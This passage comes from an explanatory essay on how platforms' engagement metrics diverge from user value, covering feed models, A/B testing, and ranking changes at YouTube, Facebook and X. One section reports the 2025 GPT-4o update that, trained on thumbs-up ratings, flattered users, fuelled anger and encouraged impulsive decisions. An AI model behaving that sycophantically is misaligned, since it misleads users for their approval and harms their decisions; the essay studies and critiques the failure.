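- q is the probability, after each item, that the planning side still wants more.
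- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive side, so that the user goes on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. While the planning side wants more, the user gains v − W per item on average, and this phase lasts for 1/(1 − q) items. After that, further items have no value to the planning side, but the user can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive side. This adds an average of p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W in lost time. Adding the phases together gives:

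expected number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected net value is below zero, the planning side does not open the app at all.

Suppose each item takes one unit of time that would be worth 1 unit of value elsewhere. Feed A gives 3 units of value per item, and the user wants to continue after each item with probability 0.8. Feed B gives 1 unit per item, and the probability of continuing is 0.9. Neither feed triggers the user's impulsive side, so p is 0. On Feed A the user sees 5 items on average and gains a net 2 units from each, for a total of 10. On Feed B the user sees 10 items on average, which doubles engagement, but the net value is 0 because each item is worth only the time it takes.

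In this example, people spend longer on Feed B because it takes longer to give them what they came for, not because they lack self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues describe someone who wants to know how to pair their earphones with their phone. One good video would answer the question, but a string of poor ones would keep the person watching for longer.

Inner conflict appears when p is above zero. If Feed A's items keep their value but now hook the user's impulsive side with probability 0.8, the user sees 9 items, 4 more than before, and the net value falls from 10 to 6. If the probability rises to about 0.91, the user sees 15 items and the net value is zero. If it rises any further, the visit is not worth starting and the user quits, so the platform sees engagement rise with each change and then drop from its highest level to zero.

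### More engagement with better or worse results

A platform can change the hidden numbers p, q and v only indirectly, through features of its content such as the length of videos or the mix of topics. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term "content manifold" for the set of combinations of p, q and v that a platform can reach. The same rise in engagement can help or harm users, depending on which way the platform moves within this set.

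The table starts from Feed A and applies their two formulas to several changes in content, with W equal to 1 throughout.

| Change in content | v | q | p | Items seen | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Slightly better items that hold interest longer | 3.05 | 0.85 | 0 | 6.7 | 13.7 |
| Less valuable items over a longer visit (Feed B) | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
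| More moreish, no better | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| More moreish and more enjoyable | 3.55 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Still more moreish and more enjoyable | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 5.5 |

Every change raises engagement, but only two leave the user better off than Feed A. The last two rows show why success in one experiment doesn't reliably predict success in the next. If moreish items are also more enjoyable, a moderate shift towards them helps the user. A platform that saw both engagement and satisfaction rise might reasonably continue, but the next step would undo the gain. This is the extremal failure that Manheim and Garrabrant described.

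Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available content, it must be more moreish, hold people's interest for longer with less valuable items, or both. They also show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising value if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value.

Suppose p never exceeds 0.05, the value of an item stays between 2.9 and 3.1, and Feed A is the best feed for users. The bound then implies that users would lose at most about 1.2 of their 10 units with the most engaging feed. These conditions might hold for a library of lectures, but a platform with millions of creators would struggle to guarantee them.

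In an extension of the model, users choose each item from a set of previews, any of which may tempt their impulsive side. If each preview has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten will. More options also help the planning side find something good. The number of options that produces the most engagement therefore tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues also construct a case where the reverse is true, because having more options can make people more selective about what they stay for.

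To find out whether its content is valuable but hard to leave, a platform could survey people after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably of this kind. The platform could also count how many people visit. Long visits by a shrinking number of people are a warning sign, because people who expect to stay longer than they want to will stay away.

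These results are theoretical, and the model simplifies people in two ways that affect its conclusions. First, it gives no weight to the impulsive side's pleasure. If each of the 4 extra items on the moreish version of Feed A brought momentary enjoyment worth 1, and the user counted it, the loss would disappear. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the planning side's preferences, and a defender of revealed preference could ask why those should always take priority. Second, the model assumes that users know how strongly the feed will tempt them, so they never keep using a platform that makes them worse off on average. People who underestimate the temptation could return to such a platform every day.

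### Evidence on self-control

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song looked for this kind of conflict in an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. They gave some participants a tool for setting their own daily time limits on apps, with any change taking effect the next day. A person whose preferences never conflicted would have little use for such a tool, because they could stop when they had had enough. Participants with the tool reduced their use of social media and similar apps by about 16 per cent.

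Other participants received money to cut down for a few weeks, and they were still using the apps less after the payments ended. This suggests that social media use is habit-forming, so current engagement partly reflects past use. The study also found that people paid little attention to how habits would affect them later and were only partly aware of their self-control problems, so users may not reliably avoid feeds that harm them.

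Using a model fitted to these results, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song attribute 31 per cent of social media use to self-control problems. The figure depends on the model, and people who join a study about screen time may be unusually keen to cut down. Even if the figure is accurate, more than two thirds of use is not due to self-control problems.

In a rough calculation with the feed model, if Feed A hooked people just enough for 31 per cent of the items they saw to be unwanted, they would see about 7.2 items and get a net value of about 7.8 instead of 10. The platform would overstate the benefit, but its users would still be much better off than without it. This result depends heavily on assuming that a wanted item is worth three times the time it takes. If it were worth only 1.3 times that time, the same number of unwanted items would more than cancel the benefit.

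### When people stay because others do

Engagement can also mislead when every user has perfect self-control. Suppose every student in a group uses a platform, and each rates life with no platform at 0, life with everyone on it at −3, and being the only one to leave at −8. Each student is 5 points better off staying than leaving alone, so they all stay, although they would all prefer the platform not to exist. Their behaviour shows that each prefers to stay while the others do, but not what they would choose together.

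Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel, Rafael Jiménez-Durán and Christopher Roth looked for this pattern among American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own accounts for four weeks while others kept theirs. They then asked how much students would value having everyone deactivate, themselves included. The researchers tied real payments to the answers, so careless answers could cost students money.

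On average, student users wanted $59 to quit TikTok and $47 to quit Instagram while everyone else stayed. By the usual measure, these sums are the platforms' value to them. But users were willing to pay $28 to have everyone leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram. The usual measure gave a positive value when the actual value was negative, because it held other people's use fixed and left out the harm that this use did to anyone who quit.

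Four weeks without a platform is different from a world in which it never existed, and college students may feel more pressure to follow their friends than older users do. The averages also hide the fact that some students were glad to have the platforms. Still, the result shows a weakness in the suggestion that a platform should count how many people come, because nearly everyone comes in a collective trap. An app that lets one person set a time limit does not free them from the trap either, because they were trying to avoid using the platform less while everyone else carries on.

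### When the score changes what people want

In these conflicts, the platform misreads a person's goals but does not change them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen examines cases where the measure does change them. His paper *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* (2021) starts from the many reasons people talk, such as to inform or comfort somebody, to make a friend laugh, or to work out what they think. Twitter, now called X, scores all of these by the same few counts of likes, retweets and followers, which mostly record quick approval. If a post annoys a reader today and changes their mind a month later, the score will not show it.

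Nguyen thinks scores are attractive for the same reason games are. Ordinary life has many conflicting goals that are hard to judge, and a game temporarily replaces them with one clear goal and an exact record of success. That does no harm in chess, since the players stop caring about capturing each other's king when the game is over. But a conversation had a purpose before anyone kept score. People who start to talk for likes may enjoy it more, but they have replaced their original purpose with a simpler one.

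Value capture is C. Thi Nguyen's term for what happens when people with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually as a number, and let that version take over their decisions (*Value Capture*, 2024). Someone takes up exercise for their health and ends up caring about the step count. A student goes to university out of curiosity and starts to care mainly about grades. Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026) asks why scoring systems can be liberating in games and draining in institutions. Part of his answer is that players choose a game and can put its goals aside, whereas institutions design metrics for their own purposes and give everyone the same ones.

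Value capture makes it harder to tell whether a proxy has failed. Suppose a woman posts recipes because she likes cooking for her friends. She begins to watch her likes, and within a year she cooks mostly what photographs well. Her engagement is high, and in a survey she says she wants more likes. Her revealed and stated preferences agree and the platform serves both, but the proxy matches her goal because her goal has moved towards it.

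Many changes in what people value are welcome, so a change alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. A runner who started out wanting to lose weight may come to love racing and be glad of it. Asking people whether they endorse the change doesn't settle whether it was good, because they will judge it by the values they have now. Nguyen objects to where the new value came from. People can't adjust a standard that a company has set for hundreds of millions of users to fit their own circumstances and experience, as they can with their own values. On this view the cook has lost something even if she is content, because she no longer works out for herself what her cooking is for, though someone who thinks that only satisfaction matters would disagree.

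Nguyen argues from examples and does not measure how often value capture happens. Accounting researchers have studied a related effect in the laboratory, called surrogation, in which people lose sight of the difference between a measure and the strategy behind it. In experiments by Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler, participants acted as managers with a strategy to carry out and imperfect measures of its success. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), participants were more likely to treat a measure as if it were the strategy when their pay depended on that measure alone than when it depended on several. In a 2013 paper, the same researchers found that participants who had helped to select the strategy were less likely to make this mistake.

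Surrogation differs from gaming because a manager who surrogates sincerely believes that raising the number is the job, so an appeal to conscience would not help. The Wells Fargo employees who opened secret accounts, by contrast, presumably knew that customers did not want them. The laboratory findings make one part of Nguyen's account more plausible, because they show that rewarding a single number can make people stop thinking about the purpose behind it. But the participants made only a few decisions in an artificial task, so the experiments cannot show that years of receiving likes change what a person cares about outside work.

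### What scores are good for

Scores also let people who have never met compare results and work towards the same end, which richer judgements cannot do. Nguyen accepts this, and draws on the historian Theodore Porter's argument that numbers can be understood far from where they were produced because they leave out the local context needed to understand a fuller description. A teacher's written comments give more information about a pupil than a grade does, but an admissions office cannot easily rank thousands of applicants by comments from teachers it does not know. Likes and viewing time similarly let a platform compare content across more languages and subjects than any team of editors could cover.

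Clear measures can also protect people who would lose out under informal judgement. A creator with no connections can cite the size of their audience, much as patients in England could cite a waiting-time limit. If a platform dropped its counts and relied on its staff's sense of quality, it would have to justify whose taste it was using, and creators would find its decisions harder to challenge.

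A number can also help people pursue their own goals. A beginner who wants to exercise may need a step count to keep going until the habit forms. The participants in *Digital Addiction* who set themselves time limits also used a crude measure, since minutes on an app are a poor guide to whether the time was well spent. But they chose the limits themselves and could change them the next day.

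## How have platforms chosen and changed what they optimise?

Most large platforms use A/B tests, which are randomised trials of design changes, to decide what to build. Some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and the company compares a chosen metric between the two groups. If the metric rises, the company usually releases the change to everybody. Over thousands of trials, that metric becomes the proxy the company optimises, whatever goal its executives have announced.

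*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at MSN Real Estate, a Microsoft site that earned a fee when visitors clicked through to its partners. The team compared six designs of the site's "Find a home" box, and the winner raised revenue by almost 10 per cent. The team wanted revenue, so choosing the metric was easy, but the test did not show whether more people found a home.

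### The bug that improved Bing's figures

Executives at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, had two main long-term goals: a larger share of all web searches and more revenue per search. When a bug in one experiment gave users very poor results, Bing appeared to do much better on both. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent, and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. People searched again when they couldn't find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because these looked more relevant beside bad results.

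Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three factors:

queries in a month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Experimenters fix the number of users in each group of an A/B test, so that number can't show whether a change helped. Queries per session is ambiguous, because a high figure may mean that people are struggling and a low one may mean that they have given up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its test criterion, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. For example, a user might normally have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each. If a bug changes this to 9 sessions with 2.5 queries each, the total rises from 20 queries to 22.5 even though the user is coming less often.

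Kohavi, Tang and Xu report in their textbook on online experiments that Bing still considers revenue, but weighs it against sessions per user and other measures of users' experience. They describe one change that greatly raised revenue without significantly harming those measures.

Sessions per user is still a proxy, and it probably suits a search engine better than a feed. People come to a search engine with a task and can easily try a rival, so a return visit is fair evidence that the last one went well. But someone who opens a social media app forty times a day may do so out of habit.

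### Pressure that nobody intends

A team can raise a metric through testing without knowing why a design works or wanting to exploit anyone. According to Kohavi and colleagues, only about a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the metric their designers meant to improve. Because designers are poor at predicting what will work, much of the choice between designs depends on test results. Experiments also quite often moved revenue up or down by 1 per cent by accident (Bing, 2013).

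If a platform releases a hundred changes that each increase the time people spend on it by 0.2 per cent, the total rises by about 22 per cent. Some of those changes may have made the service better and others may only have made it harder to leave, but if the platform's tests measure time alone, it will approve both.

Sometimes a metric changes even though users' behaviour doesn't. In another of Microsoft's experiments, engineers added code that ran whenever someone clicked on a search result. The code slowed the page slightly, yet the number of recorded clicks went up. Browsers often moved to the next page before they had finished sending the record of a click, and the delay gave them more time to send it.

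Autoplay makes a similar problem permanent, because a minute of viewing no longer shows that the viewer chose the video. If 1,000 people finish a video, 400 of them might choose to watch another. With autoplay, the next video starts for all 1,000, and 600 might watch it. The extra 200 may include people who are glad they saw it and people who didn't bother to stop it. The platform records the same viewing for both groups, so if it trains its recommendations on that record, it treats the second group's inaction as interest.

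Infinite scroll removes the end of the page, where readers once had to click to see more. That click gave them a moment to stop and gave the platform some evidence that they wanted to continue. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, people who have had enough keep scrolling until an item fails to hold their attention. The end of a page would give them another chance to leave.

Visible counters affect both readers and writers. When readers can see earlier votes, those votes influence their own. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor showed this in *Social Influence Bias* (2013), an experiment on a news site where readers could vote comments up or down. They gave some comments a single false upvote at the start, and those comments ended up with ratings about 25 per cent higher on average. For the people who post, a public count is also a target, which is the starting point for Nguyen's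 account of value capture.

Cooper and Arnao, who work on technology policy at Georgetown University, argue that such designs persist because competition is weak. Users pay nothing, so a platform cannot raise their price, and it earns more by selling their attention. People also stay because their friends do. On this view, companies lack a reason to measure satisfaction well. TikTok complicates this argument because it entered the market and grew very fast. Cooper and Arnao reply that it competed by predicting engagement better, and that its rivals copied it.

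### Sending fewer notifications

The length of a test matters as much as the choice of metric. Notifications bring people back to an app at once, so a short test will usually favour sending more of them. A post by Facebook's data scientists, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), describes a year-long test in which one group of users received only a few notifications. Their use of Facebook fell at first and then slowly recovered. After a year, they were using it more than people who received the usual number, and they were more satisfied.

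The Bing team described a two-week trial as typical, and this change would have failed a trial of that length. The finding shows that a company can fail even by its own measure if it stops measuring too soon. It does not show that Facebook use is good for people, since more use is still only more engagement. However, a year is a long time for a product team to wait, and few changes can have their own year-long trial.

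Instagram, which Meta also owns, found a way to send fewer notifications without waiting. Its earlier model sent the ones that people were most likely to click. Meta (2022) explains that engineers replaced this with an estimate of how much each notification would change what the person did. The difference is easiest to see with two invented users:

| | Clicks the notification | Opens the app without it | Opens the app with it |
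|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy user | 60% | 98% | 99% |
| Occasional user | 15% | 10% | 25% |

Clicks had been a poor proxy even for the company's narrow goal of bringing people back. The old model would pick the heavy user, who was going to open the app anyway, over the occasional user, for whom the notification makes 15 times as much difference. With the new model, which would pick the occasional user, Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement.

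Facebook now estimates how likely people are to want a notification, as well as how likely they are to open the app because of it. But according to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*, it estimates whether a person wants a notification partly from how many of the same type they have clicked before.

### From clicks to satisfaction on YouTube

YouTube has changed its proxy more openly than most platforms. In its own history of its recommendation system, YouTube says that it first ranked videos by popularity, then used clicks to personalise recommendations, assuming that people click on what they want to watch. By 2011 it had noticed that a click counted as a success even when the video disappointed the viewer. A tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match, for example, might click on two promising titles in a row and each time find somebody in a bedroom talking about the match.

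In 2012 YouTube added watch time to the measures it optimised, taking into account which videos people watched and for how long. Views immediately fell by 20 per cent. The company kept the change, reasoning that the lost views had been worth little. The change was an improvement for viewers such as a tennis fan who would leave a commentary filmed in someone's bedroom after a few seconds but watch twenty minutes of match highlights.

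Watch time had its own weakness, since people also spend hours on videos they later regret. YouTube therefore began to ask viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and to count only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendations in 2016 to focus on satisfaction. In a simplified version:

valued watch time = minutes watched × probability of a four- or five-star rating

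If a platform scores videos by multiplying average watch time in minutes by the share of viewers who rate them highly, a video watched for 20 minutes and rated highly by half its viewers scores 10. One watched for 12 minutes and rated highly by 90 per cent scores 10.8. Ranking by watch time alone would put the first video on top.

Few people answer the surveys, so YouTube trains a model on the answers it gets to predict everyone else's ratings. It checks the predictions against answers held out of the training. This shows whether the model predicts survey answers well, but not whether people who ignore surveys feel the same as those who fill them in, or whether a rating given straight after a video matches what the viewer thinks the next day.

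Even a perfect measure of satisfaction would leave out effects on other people. A viewer might be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, to use YouTube's example. YouTube therefore added a separate measure of quality for news and information. Human raters follow published guidelines to assess how trustworthy a video is and how close it comes to breaking YouTube's rules, and YouTube uses a model to extend their judgements to the whole site. When YouTube began demoting this "borderline" content in 2019, the time viewers in the United States spent watching it through recommendations outside their subscriptions fell by 70 per cent.

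These demotions need not reduce total engagement. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months compared with leaving them alone. As with Facebook's notifications, something that attracts people in the moment can put them off the service. The figures come from YouTube, which has an interest in showing that acting responsibly is good for business.

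YouTube has added new signals while keeping its old ones. According to its current help pages, its recommendation system aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise long-term satisfaction. YouTube still judges a video by whether people choose it and how long they watch, but also by whether they enjoyed it. TikTok's two key metrics, by contrast, are time spent in the app and continued use, according to Cooper and Arnao.

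### Facebook's points for comments and anger

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", particularly between friends and family, over videos and news that people consumed passively. He expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal, citing internal documents, reported a second motive. Comments, likes and shares had declined during 2017, which worried Facebook's staff.

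According to the Journal, the new formula gave a like one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. Multipliers then adjusted the score for how close the two people were. The weighting was partly reasonable, because a comment takes more effort than a like, and a long exchange with a friend is probably worth more to most people than another viral video. But people also comment when they are angry, so a quarrel counted as an especially meaningful interaction. Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now reached more people.

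The Washington Post reported more about the emoji in October 2021, also from internal documents. From 2017 Facebook had counted every reaction, including the angry face, as worth five likes. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. The company lowered the weight of reactions in steps, and in September 2020 it set the weight of the angry face to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content. Staff had argued for years about how much such a change would reduce engagement, but users' activity on Facebook did not measurably fall.

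Zuckerberg had already described a more general problem in *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (2018). He wrote that people engage more with posts as they get closer to the limit of what a platform allows, even when people say afterwards that they dislike them. He added that this seemed to happen wherever Facebook drew the line. A stricter rule would therefore remove the worst posts and make the next worst the most engaging. His remedy, which Packt Hub summarised at the time, was to demote borderline posts so that they would get less distribution as they approached the line.

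YouTube disputes part of this in its history of the recommendation system. It denies that borderline videos are more engaging on average, and points out that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than videos saying that the Earth is round. Total views are weak evidence for this, because a video that YouTube seldom shows can get few views and still be very engaging to the people who see it. Both companies may also be right about their own services, since people can react to a shocking post in a feed in a second but take minutes to watch a video.

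Facebook later reduced the role of predicted comments and shares, starting with posts about politics and health. In January 2025 Meta partly reversed this for political posts, announcing that it would again treat those from accounts people follow more like other content and rank them by signals such as likes and views. Facebook and Instagram still order their recommendations largely by predictions of what people will tap, watch and respond to, as Cooper and Arnao describe.

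### What X rewards

Elon Musk, who owns X, has stated a goal that comes unusually close to distinguishing engagement from value. In January 2025, he wrote that the aim was to "maximize unregretted user-seconds", and that negativity increased the time people spent but not the time they were glad to have spent (Social Media Today, 2025). A year earlier, he had celebrated the total time spent on the platform, whether or not users regretted it. Robison (2024) described a graph he posted in which that total averaged 360.7 billion seconds, or about 100 million hours, over a week.

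Outsiders can check this goal against some of the code. In March 2023 the company, then called Twitter, became the first major platform to publish its formula for engagement. The researcher Sol Messing summarised the weights: compared with a retweet, a like counted for half as much, a reply for 27 times as much, and a reply that the author answered for 75 times as much. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed the fact that the formula gave a large negative weight to signs that a user didn't want a post, and apparently ignored how long people paused over one. He argued that rewarding pauses promotes trashy posts that people can't help staring at.

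Narayanan also explained that such a release shows little, because the models that predict each person's behaviour and the data behind them stay private. Outsiders therefore can't work out why a given user saw a given post. The weights alone also don't show how people respond to the feed or how the feed changes in response.

X began a new series of releases in January 2026, when Musk promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land (2026). Writing for a Russian technology site, Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added the weights it actually uses on 13 August. According to the code walk-through *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X applies the usual engagement formula to a few thousand posts for each user, using about sixty predicted actions per post. It then selects 50 and shows about 35.

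Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take that action. A report had a weight of −234 and a like 0.5, which users soon misread to mean that one report wiped out 468 likes. Reports are very rare, and a 1-in-5,000 chance of one subtracts about 0.05 points, roughly what a 9 per cent chance of a like adds.

X has kept adjusting these values. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, lists the values from early December 2026. The table shows them beside those from August.

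| Predicted action | August 2026 | December 2026 | August, in likes | December, in likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 | 1 | 1 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 | −86 | −79 |
| Report | −234 | −234 | −468 | −331 |

Mick presents the bigger penalty for "not interested" as a tightening, which is true compared with replies. But the penalty has shrunk compared with likes since August, because X raised the weight of a like by more. A post that collects likes and annoys some people may therefore do better now than in the summer, unless the predictions have also changed.

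Replies have caused X the most trouble. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) covers a study of 715 American users whose feeds researchers recorded in September and October 2024. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match the values they professed, while posts the algorithm amplified tended to go against those values. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of people's interactions, but the mismatch arose from them because people often replied to posts they disliked. The algorithm seemed to learn a lot from those replies and show people more posts of the same kind. The study was observational, so it can't rule out other explanations. The pattern was stronger among Democrats, and the researchers could not determine why.

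Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, largely accepted the diagnosis. He told his followers in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the biggest source of "ragebait", meaning posts designed to provoke anger. X had responded in July by boosting replies to friends' posts, and he said ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* shows that X added 15 to a base weight of 5, which quadrupled the weight, although Bier called it a 15-fold boost. The boost applies only to original posts by people who follow each other.

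For example, a user might have a 4 per cent chance of replying to a stranger's provocative post and a 2 per cent chance of replying to a friend's holiday photo. At a weight of 5, the stranger's post scores 0.20, which drops to 0.15 because X takes a quarter off the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. The photo scores only 0.10, but the boost raises that to 0.40 and puts it above the stranger's post. X did not have to distinguish friendly replies from angry ones, because who wrote the post turned out to be a rough guide to which kind it would get. Bier published no data with his claim, so his word is the only evidence for the size of the improvement.

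With its December release, X began labelling posts that try to bait people into replying, sharing or clicking. Its documentation says that X will not count predicted replies to a post with the reply label. Mick could not confirm that this rule is in force because one switch is missing from the public code.

Neither Mick nor *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes any prediction of regret. The nearest things are the penalties for "not interested", mutes, blocks and reports, and a place in the feed where X sometimes puts a survey. Someone who regrets an hour of scrolling may never press any of those buttons. The August formula also added 0.004 points for each second that X expected a user to look at a post, the kind of signal Narayanan had been glad not to find in 2023. The weight is small, with 125 expected seconds adding as much as one like predicted with certainty. X now takes more care over anger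 in its formula than it did, but the formula still measures the time people spend better than it measures whether they regret it.

### How user ratings made a chatbot flattering

Chatbot companies also learn from users' reactions. After a language model has learned to produce text, developers train it further on its answers to prompts. They score the answers with several reward signals and adjust the model to make higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this went wrong in an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT.

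OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. It added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This was sensible to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model praised users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

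Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update on the basis of the favourable results. The A/B test could not have been much of a safeguard, because it relied on thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers and how much they used the model. It could therefore miss the same problem as the signal that had helped to cause it.

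The company changed the model's instructions on the Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, and began restoring the previous version the next day. It detected the failure much faster than Facebook detected the problem with the angry face, probably because anyone who reads a few answers can spot flattery, whereas a feed fills with quarrels slowly and looks different to every user.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results were good, and to give more weight to testers' judgement. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also conceded that one default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. In August 2025 it wrote that it did not want to judge ChatGPT by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people had done what they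 came to do. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month, and the model's technical report includes a sycophancy test on which lower scores are better. GPT-5 scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o.

Many users disliked the replacement and asked for GPT-4o back because they had grown attached to its warmth. OpenAI restored it to paying subscribers within days, but finally withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then the company had decided, as YouTube had with flat-earth videos, that users' approval could not be the only test. Some users thought the company should not be the one to decide this.

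## What do experiments on feeds show?

Platforms publish few of their own tests, and most of those measure engagement. Independent researchers have therefore run their own experiments, usually comparing an engagement-ranked feed with a chronological one. They ask whether people want the posts that ranking selects, and whether those posts change what people believe and do. Ranking clearly changes what people see, but the evidence that it changes belief and behaviour is much more mixed.

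### What engagement ranking puts in the feed

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 American Twitter users over about two weeks in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, using a browser extension, and the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants rated both sets, mixed together in random order. Because everyone rated tweets from both of their own feeds, differences between people could not explain the results.

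The ranked tweets were angrier than the chronological ones by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile towards political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, an average political tweet in the ranked feed would be angrier than about 77 per cent of political tweets in the chronological feed.

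Readers felt angrier after the ranked tweets, by 0.27 standard deviations, but also slightly happier, by 0.12. Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, because platforms keep the designs that bring people back.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) studied the same platform that summer, around the time it was renamed X. Several hundred participants let a browser extension record the first 100 posts in both their algorithmic and chronological feeds. The median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological feed. Posts from news organisations were 58 per cent less common in the algorithmic feed, while posts from political activists were 27 per cent more common. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more common and liberal posts 3 per cent.

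These figures do not show why X's algorithm favoured conservative posts. Gauthier and colleagues point to an earlier study that found a similar tilt when Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company.

Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, lets anyone build a feed, so Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, built three. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users, all Democrats or Republicans, to one of these feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election:

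- An engagement feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, based on each user's past activity and on what was popular across Bluesky.
- A chronological feed served as the comparison.
- A "diversified extremity" feed started from the engagement ranking, but demoted political posts that were toxic or came from very frequent posters, and promoted constructive ones.

Of the 2,000 people who enrolled, 1,834 logged in to their feed at least once and 1,475 completed the study. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that moral outrage and political content were more common in the engagement feed than in the chronological one, by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it. *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school publication Kellogg Insight, puts the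 post-election figure at 57.3 per cent for political posts alone.

Posts from accounts that users did not follow were more toxic than posts from accounts they followed. At the peak, 15.8 per cent of the former were toxic, compared with 10.0 per cent of the latter. An engagement feed can therefore become more toxic by adding strangers' posts, even if it does not favour the most toxic posts from accounts that users follow.

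### Do people want the posts that ranking selects?

Showing people angry posts isn't necessarily a failure, since some people may want them. Milli and colleagues tested this by asking participants, for each tweet they had rated, whether they wanted to see more like it. Across all topics, participants slightly preferred the tweets Twitter had ranked highly to those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its choice of political tweets less (by 0.18 standard deviations).

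Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so engagement ranking met the company's goal. Compared with a chronological feed, it served users' stated preferences slightly better overall but worse on politics. A platform that measured only average satisfaction could miss the problem with political content.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used the broader standard of people's basic values. This is the study of 715 X users that linked unwanted posts to replies. Participants said how much they cared about 19 values, such as tradition, caring for others and protecting nature, and a language model identified the values expressed in the posts in their feeds. The researchers then compared each person's ranking of the values with a ranking by how strongly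 X amplified them. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly, and −1 would mean one was the reverse of the other.

| Compared with a person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the person liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the person reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the person replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The average correlation was 0.30 for all posts from the accounts people followed, so the mismatch arose when X chose among those posts. A repeat of the study again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04), so the mismatch is much better established for Democrats.

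The explanation based on replies has weaker support than the finding itself. The researchers analysed only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of the 961 would be replies. Epstein and colleagues also found that the most popular posts across X fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. That could produce some of the gap between the parties even if individual users' replies had no influence.

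### Two alternative rankings

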